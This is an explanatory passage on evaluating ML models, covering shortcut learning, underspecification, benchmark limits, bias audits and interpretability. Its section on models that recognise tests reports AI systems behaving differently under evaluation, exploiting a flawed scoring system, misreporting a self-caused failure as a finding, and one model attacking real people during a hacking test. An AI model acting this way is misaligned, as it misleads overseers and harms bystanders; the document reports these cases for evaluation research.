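Real networks have picked up cues like this marker. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested the networks on X-rays from Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on another institution's images than on held-out images from its own.

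Networks could also identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. This was useful for predicting pneumonia, because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed it and only about 1% of the NIH images did. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on the combined images reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Indiana's patients and equipment also differed in other ways, so the hospital cue may not account for the whole drop.

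In another case, cited by D'Amour and colleagues, Winkler and others studied a skin cancer network that relied strongly on surgical ink around lesions. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the network was partly copying their judgement. In use, the network would help doctors make that judgement before they had marked the lesion.

The ink and the hospital both helped to predict the diagnosis in the test data. A doctor may have marked a lesion because of something the photograph doesn't show, in which case a network that ignored the ink would get a lower held-out score than one that used it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the best-scoring model is bound to rely on such cues.

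They put the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk in the same class, because every accurate model of those hospital records had to include that pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts how the fault was discovered. The most accurate model in the original 1990s project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The researchers supposed that the network had learned it too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

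### When training could have gone either way

A network can also fail in a new setting even when its training data would have allowed a good solution. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. These models may behave quite differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure selects the right one. The idea is close to Breiman's Rashomon effect, but D'Amour and colleagues are concerned with how the models behave in use rather than with their differing explanations of the data.

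A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Let x₁ be 1 if an X-ray shows the lung sign and x₂ be 1 if it has the marker, and suppose that in the training images the two always occur together and always mean pneumonia. The model

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

makes no errors on these images whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Since the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts from w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3. A run that starts from −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models get a perfect score on held-out images from the same hospital. At a hospital that uses no markers, a patient with the lung sign gets an output of 0.7 from the first model and 0.2 from the second. If the cut-off is 0.5, the first model catches every case and the second misses every one. The only cause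 of the difference is the starting weights, which nobody thought about.

A random seed is a number that starts a computer's random number generator. Developers usually choose it arbitrarily, and it determines a model's starting weights and often the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from electronic health records. In each field, they took a training procedure comparable to those companies use in real products, kept the data and the type of model the same, and varied only arbitrary choices, such as the seed, that did not affect held-out performance. They then gave the resulting models stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to check for behaviour that matters in practice.

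They found underspecification in all four fields. Models that were equally good on held-out data differed in how well they handled changed inputs and in how fairly they performed across groups. Even changing only the seed could produce models with different shortcuts. The stress tests affected the models' scores by different amounts, whereas a structural failure would have lowered them all by a similar amount. The experiments therefore give a good reason to distrust a single trained model with a high score. They don't show how much the copies of another network will differ, so its developers have to measure that themselves.

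### The order of work

A hospital or developer with limited time should start with the tests that most directly measure what it wants to know, and look inside the network later.

A network that detects pneumonia should be tested at a second hospital, which should hide the network's outputs from the doctors who make the diagnoses and report a margin of error for both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. To measure a catch rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs about 250 confirmed pneumonia cases. If 5% of its images show pneumonia, it needs about 5,000 images. One extra site can't show how much performance varies between hospitals, so a developer who plans to sell to a hundred hospitals should test at several that differ in patients and equipment.

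**Build stress sets.** D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified test divides the ordinary test data into groups, for example by age or by type of scanner, and compares the scores.
- A shifted test changes the data as a whole, by adding noise to every image or by using a different instrument.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in a single input and checks whether the output responds as it should. A tester might cover the marker on each film with a plain patch. The diagnosis stays the same, so the output should too.

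The contrastive test gives the clearest evidence about a particular cue, but somebody has to suspect the cue first.

**Comparing retrained copies.** Suppose the developer trains ten copies with different seeds. All of them score about 90% at the first hospital, but on 500 images from a new scanner they range from 71% to 88%. With 500 images, the scores of ten equally good copies would usually span no more than 5 or 6 points by chance, so these copies really do differ. The developer can keep the best one, but should test it on fresh images from the new scanner, because chance probably raised its score. If all ten copies had scored between 70% and 73%, choosing among them would have been pointless. The fault would more likely lie in the training data, and the developer would need images from other scanners. D'Amour and colleagues add that steering training towards the right kind of solution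 need not reduce held-out performance.

**Inspecting the internals.** By this stage, the developer knows that some copies fail on the new scanner but may not know why. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the output, may highlight a corner of the film that shows no lung. Studying the network's internal features, the input properties it represents, may reveal a group of units that responds to the marker. Either finding suggests a new contrastive test. Inspection can also reveal untested conditions that might cause errors, such as a hospital that puts its markers on healthy patients.

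But finding a cue is not enough to predict a score. Imagine a third network that relies on the lung sign in the 60% of images where the sign is clear and on the marker in the other 40%. It also scores 90% at the first hospital. Elsewhere, it is right on 90% of the images with a clear sign and 50% of the rest, so it scores 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. A researcher who had found the units for the marker would still need the 40% and the 50% to predict that score, and the simplest way to learn both is to test the network's behaviour.

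There is some evidence that internal measurements can improve forecasts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. They first identified internal variables that help cause the answer. One method checks whether the model has computed these variables for a given question, and the other predicts correctness from their values. On questions unlike those used to set up the predictors, both methods did better than predictors built on features with no known causal role. The approach depends on researchers finding the right variables first, and it predicts whether single answers are correct, which is easier to define than how a model will behave over months of use.

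In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural methods are weak against some serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. But they think it is unclear whether current methods of studying a network's internals can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss. Until that is clearer, a developer should inspect a network's internals to decide what to test next, but not as a substitute for testing.

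### Benchmark scores and real work

Language models do a much wider range of work than an X-ray network, and no test set can represent all of it. Developers usually compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on work its own staff do, so it can compare the two kinds of score.

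Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the work test run in October in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

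Scores on the index did not predict results on the work tasks well. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, at 169 to 166, but both met 65% of the requirements on the work tasks. Epoch tested newer versions in November, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models were nearly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task.

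Some of the 17-point gap may be due to chance. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 8.5. The gap is twice that, which is just about large enough to be convincing. It would be more convincing if both models scored low on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty would then partly cancel out.

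A single index can also hide differences that users would notice. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an earlier set of index scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall score would have picked the wrong one. Results on other tests of professional work depend on which professions the tests cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering.

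*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' usefulness. Benchmark tasks tend to be easy to grade, designers often set their difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and developers sometimes train models for the test. A test with a single right answer would often have missed the mistakes that models made on Epoch's tasks. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

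Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Claude Fable 5.1 usually made acceptable basic charts at the first attempt, and Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Other organizations can also test a model on a sample of their own work, much like the second hospital's local test, and mark the results as they would a colleague's.

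### Models that recognize a test

Unlike an X-ray network, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can often tell from its instructions or surroundings that it is probably in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to do something harmful.

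To see why this matters, let r be the share of test runs in which a model takes the situation to be a test, a the rate of harmful actions in those runs, and b the rate in the remaining ones. The tester observes the average:

observed rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, a equals b and the test is no less informative. But suppose r is 0.96 and the observed rate of harm is 1%. If the model never does harm when it thinks it is in a test, a is 0 and b is 0.01/0.04 = 25%. An observed rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any b from 0 to 25%. In deployment, b is the rate that matters, because the model has less reason to suspect a test.

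The tester could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but there would be just 40 of these in 1,000. Even if none of the 40 contained a harmful action, the true rate could be as high as 7%, whereas 1,000 runs without one would normally put the limit at 0.3%. Running more tests of the same kind would lower that limit only slowly, and the 40 runs may be unusual in other ways. The calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not have concluded that it is.

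Researchers have to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and the first results are mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model about 30%. Yet on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a low rate of cheating on obvious traps may be a poor predictor of how a model behaves when the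 temptation is less obvious.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how models acting as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

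The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. In the extra line, peralice disclosed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour. If models respond mainly to what a test appears to measure, a safety test can make them look better or worse than they are in use, so a tester cannot correct for this by always lowering the score.

Bad behaviour in a test is still important evidence. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A tester who dismissed such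 attacks on the grounds that the model believed them harmless would have missed a warning about what it did to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

Testers can make tests more like real use, or compare test results with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring during actual use alongside fixed tests.

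Looking inside the model may also help, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic searches a model's internal activity for unspoken signs of recognition, then suppresses them and studies the result. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company reported that internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% shows that recognition often mattered to what the model did, but a tester cannot tell from it whether harmful actions are more or less likely in deployment. To find out, the tester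 has to compare the rate of harmful actions with and without the suppression, and check that the suppression has not changed anything else that affects the model's choices.

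## Detecting bias

A good average score can hide large differences between groups of people. Lipton noted that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race, and that demands for fairness therefore often lead to demands for interpretable models. But an auditor can usually find out whether a model treats groups differently without interpreting it, using only its outputs and a record of what happened to the people. To explain a difference, the auditor also needs to know what data the developers trained the model on, what they trained it to predict, and sometimes what happens inside it. Correcting the difference requires changing the data, the target or the model, and then measuring the groups again.

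### Comparing errors between groups

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 850/1,000 = 85% | 850/1,000 = 85% |
| Miss rate | 50/500 = 10% | 100/200 = 50% |
| False alarm rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/800 = 6% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 450/550 = 82% | 100/150 = 67% |

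The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it is five times as likely to miss a sick person in group B as in group A. These misses don't lower its accuracy for group B much because most people in the group are healthy, and the model is usually right about them. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error on the miss rates are about 3 and 7 percentage points.

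The auditor still has to decide which rates ought to be equal. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe two popular definitions of fairness. Under equalised odds, people with the same true state Y get each prediction Ŷ at the same rate in every group G:

P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = b)

Under calibration, the same prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group:

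P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = a) = P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = b)

The screening model satisfies neither definition. If its developers brought group B's miss rate to 10% and its false alarm rate to 20%, to match group A, the model would find 180 of the 200 cases and raise 160 false alarms. Only 180/340 = 53% of its alarms in group B would then be correct, compared with 82% in group A. When a condition is more common in one group, a model that makes mistakes cannot in general satisfy both definitions. This was part of the dispute over COMPAS, the re-arrest score. ProPublica accused it of discrimination because it violated equalised odds, and its maker replied that it was calibrated. Both claims about the figures could be true. For a disease that is dangerous if untreated, the miss rate is probably the rate to compare between groups.

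An auditor can sometimes detect bias without data on outcomes. If two job applicants differ only in their names, a fair screener should give them the same answer, so the auditor doesn't need to know which answer is right. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real US job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models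 to behave may have caused the reversal, but an audit of outputs cannot test that explanation.

Such audits have legal uses. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face a class action for discrimination; nearly all of the largest US companies use its screening software. However, *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that experiments that change names can underestimate discrimination, because few other aspects of ethnicity can be tested this way.

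### A health-care program with the wrong target

A comparison of groups can also mislead if it uses the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

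Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Counts of diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

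The program did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that poverty made care harder to reach and that many Black patients had less trust in the health system. Since less money was spent on equally sick Black patients, the program underestimated their need for care even though it predicted their costs accurately.

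The bias therefore came from the target, and the researchers found this without inspecting the program's weights. Someone who studied the weights without questioning the target might have concluded that the program was working well. Besides the program's outputs, the researchers needed to know its inputs and its target, which outside auditors of commercial software often don't know.

The researchers tested the explanation by training three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic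 conditions than white patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

### Why deleting a protected attribute is not enough

Leaving out race did not protect Black patients, and it often fails in other settings because of proxies. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute such as race or sex.

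Suppose a lender's staff have approved 70% of applicants from group A but only 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from group B. The groups are the same size, but 80% of group A lives in the north of the city and 80% of group B lives in the south. The lender trains a model on these decisions with address as its only input. The past approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% in the north and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% in the south. If the model approves everyone whose estimated chance of approval is above 60%, it approves every applicant from the north and none from the south. That is 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 60. Leaving out group membership still helped a little, since a model that had it as an input would have approved all of group A and none of group B.

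The lender could delete the address too, but other inputs may carry the same information. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a person's number of previous offences, which can reflect biased policing. They warn that researchers may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data. In hiring, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that hobbies and references to languages can bias a language model even after applicants' names are removed. An organization should also keep a separate record of the protected attribute for its auditors, who cannot compare the groups without it.

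### What a coefficient for gender shows

People who can read a model's parameters may still draw the wrong conclusion about bias. The salary regression that Breiman criticized included gender and 25 measures of academic performance, and the coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level. If the coefficient for women were −$3,000, the equation would put a woman's salary $3,000 below that of a man with the same 25 measures. Significance at the 5% level means that, if the equation had the right form and gender made no difference, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time. Breiman asked whether this inference makes sense when the sample is the university's whole faculty, and whether the data could answer the question at all.

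Like the weight for flu vaccination, the gender coefficient may change if the equation includes another input. Suppose engineers earn $100,000 and historians earn $80,000, whether they are men or women, and 60% of the men but only 20% of the women are engineers. Men then earn $92,000 on average and women $84,000. If the 25 measures are unrelated to a person's field and are the same for both sexes, the gender coefficient will be −$8,000, even though men and women in the same field earn the same.

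A coefficient of zero would not rule out discrimination either. Suppose a university pays everyone an extra $500 a year for each published paper, but gives women so little time for research that they publish ten fewer papers. Women then earn $5,000 less a year, and the difference in papers accounts for the whole gap in the regression.

The coefficient does show a difference in pay that a linear equation with the 25 measures does not account for. That is a good reason to examine hiring, fields and research time. The coefficient would establish more if the university used the equation to set salaries, because the −$3,000 would then be part of the rule that decided women's pay. In the study, it was only an estimate of how people had made those decisions.

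### Dividing the credit for an output

A neural network has no single coefficient for each input, so feature attribution methods assign each input a contribution to one output. A common choice is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what an input adds to the output over every order in which the inputs could be introduced.

Suppose a lender's network gives an applicant a risk score of 90. Replacing both her income and her address with typical values lowers the score to 40. From there, restoring only her real income raises it to 50, and restoring only her real address raises it to 60.

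| Order | Added by income | Added by address |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 − 40 = 10 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Address first | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The shares add up to 50, the difference between her score and the typical one. Ten inputs can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually estimate the averages. The shares depend on which values count as typical.

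An auditor who sees 30 points for the address knows that it mattered for this applicant, but not whether it acts as a proxy for race or reflects something the lender may properly consider. For the health-care program, race would have received no credit because it was not an input.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

For images, attribution methods produce saliency maps, which might reveal a shortcut like the hospital cues that pneumonia networks have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks on images in which they had planted shortcuts. In one data set, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted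 a network as relying on a shortcut only if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of the network's answers to the class associated with it.

When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, maps from four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. But maps from a normal network, which did not rely on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor could easily have concluded that it did. If the auditor had only images without the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal that a network relied on it. All the methods had trouble with the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

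Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made these participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for a concept named in advance rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

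Later results are more favourable to some methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing kinds of explanation and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. In user tests described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), three attribution methods significantly improved people's predictions of what a biased model would do. None of the methods helped people understand a model's failures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Predicting a model's answers is also easier than recognizing that it has a fault. *ViG-Bias* (2024) found that when the shortcut misled a classifier of blond hair, the maps overlapped with the face more than they should, but the researchers already knew which cases to examine.

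Other methods search the model itself. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a way to find and name shortcuts from a model's weights, without any examples on which the shortcut fails. Someone still has to judge what the search finds. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual behaviour inside a medical model may be a valid but rarely used strategy, so experts often have to inspect it by hand. A developer who wants to hide a bias can also build a model whose explanations don't reveal it.

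### Correcting bias inside language models

A language model's explanation of its decision may leave out a bias that affected it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants and compared résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when these signs were altered, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

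All the models were instructed not to discriminate, and in a simple version of the task this kept the racial gap in interview rates below about 2 percentage points. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing diversity-related phrases from a company's description made little difference. When résumés had no names, models still favoured applicants connected with historically Black colleges over those connected with mostly white ones.

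To correct the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the numbers that the units produce while a model reads a text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the line from one average to the other as the direction for race. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is a direction of length 1, v · u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint of the two averages. If the averages lie at 1 and 3, then b = 2, and with u = (1, 0) the activation (2.8, 5) becomes (2, 5). Every activation ends up at the same position along the race direction, and its other number does not change. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer.

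The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, on four open models for which instructions alone had failed. The directions came from simple invented texts, yet the edit worked on real résumés and even on the college cues. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and usually left out the detailed job description a real recruiter would supply. A company that can only send queries to a model cannot make such an edit itself.

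Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had less success with medical text. They applied sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into more interpretable features, to two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A feature that responded to "African American" also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they strengthened it, the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a corresponding feature for white patients had little effect. The models' reasoning again did not mention race.

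This experiment shows that the models had learned a harmful association, but not how much it affects their ordinary decisions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that researchers often blur the distinction between diagnosing a model and intervening in it, and here the two gave different results. When one model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the race feature reduced it to 46%. But in five tests with more realistic medical cases, switching off several race features had almost no effect, while an instruction significantly reduced the bias in four and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in complex cases, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical information.

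The two studies used different models, tasks and edits, so they don't show whether editing or prompting is better in general. Other evidence also suggests prompting is unreliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried asking models to explain their hiring decisions and adding a statement supporting diversity. Neither consistently reduced gender bias, and asking for an explanation made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

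### When to open the model

An auditor can search for unsuspected biases without looking inside the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method that proposes possible biases, tests whether they change a model's decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, and reports those not mentioned in the model's reasoning. Such a search can find only biases that a person or another model proposes. An auditor may find clues to others in the model's internal features, as Ahsan and Wallace did when they found the feature that linked race with imprisonment.

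An auditor of the screening model that missed half the cases in group B should begin with the data. Perhaps doctors had diagnosed the disease less reliably in that group, or the training set contained too few of its members. If neither explains the gap, inspecting the model may reveal that it relies on a cue, such as a type of scanner that clinics serving group B rarely use. The auditor can then change the cue and check whether the model detects the cases it missed.

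Examining a model's internals is also worthwhile when a correction has to work in more situations than anyone can test, as with hiring prompts. But developers should repeat the comparison between groups after any edit, because information that no longer affects the output in one test may still affect it in another. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), an edit to the language model Llama-2-7B made it favour words for the other gender in 99.2% of cases. A newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender from the edited activations 63.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

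## Why single weights are hard to interpret

A single weight in a linear regression can be interpreted. An input's weight, or coefficient, is the amount the prediction changes when that input increases by one unit and every other input in the equation stays the same. The coefficient's meaning therefore depends on which other inputs the equation contains.

### What a coefficient means

In the invented flu population, the weight for vaccination was +6.4 percentage points when it was the only input and −6.5 points when the model also had an input for age group. The link between the two figures is simple. The larger model gives old age a weight of +21.5 points. Of the vaccinated people 80% are old, compared with 20% of the unvaccinated, so the vaccinated have 0.6 × 21.5 = 12.9 points of extra risk that comes from their age. A model with no input for age attributes those points to the vaccine:

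−6.5 + 0.6 × 21.5 = +6.4

The same calculation works for any input that a linear model leaves out. The other weights stay the same only if the missing input has no weight of its own or is unrelated to the other inputs. Lipton mentions infancy and immune deficiency as further inputs that could affect the weight for vaccination, so −6.5 could change too. Both weights are correct, but one compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, and the other compares people of the same age group.

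Most weights in a neural network lead into or out of hidden units, the units in the middle layers, rather than connecting a named input directly to the output. Nobody has said what those hidden units stand for.

### Two networks that pass the same test

The nine-parameter network that detects whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1 computes a function that logicians call exclusive-or. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the usual name for the activation function that replaces negative sums by zero, it can be written in one line. Another network computes exclusive-or with different weights:

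Network 1: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network 2: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| Inputs | Hidden units, network 1 | Output, network 1 | Hidden units, network 2 | Output, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network 1 adds up its inputs and makes a correction when the total goes above 1. Network 2 measures how far apart its inputs are. The weight from x₁ to the first hidden unit is 1 in both networks, so nobody could tell from the weight alone whether it contributes to a total, as in network 1, or to a comparison, as in network 2.

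Neither network could compute exclusive-or with a single unit. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a textbook that uses the weights of network 1 as an example, recounts Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 proof of this. A single unit with an on-off output divides the plane of inputs with a straight line and switches on for the points on one side. No straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Exclusive-or therefore takes several units, so it makes little sense to look for a single weight that computes it.

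Both networks score perfectly on the four binary inputs, so their weights can't be worked out from those results. Many further tests wouldn't help either, because the networks also agree whenever one input is 0 or 1 and the other is anywhere between 0 and 1. They disagree only when both inputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they disagree most at (0.5, 0.5).

But someone who has the weights doesn't need to run that test, because putting 0.5 into the two formulas gives 1 and 0. The weights determine each network's output for every input, including inputs that no tester thought of. Although exclusive-or has no right answer at (0.5, 0.5), a user might enter the probabilities of two independent events to find the chance that exactly one happens. The right answer would then be 0.5, and both networks would be wrong by 0.5, in opposite directions. Their disagreement is a small example of underspecification.

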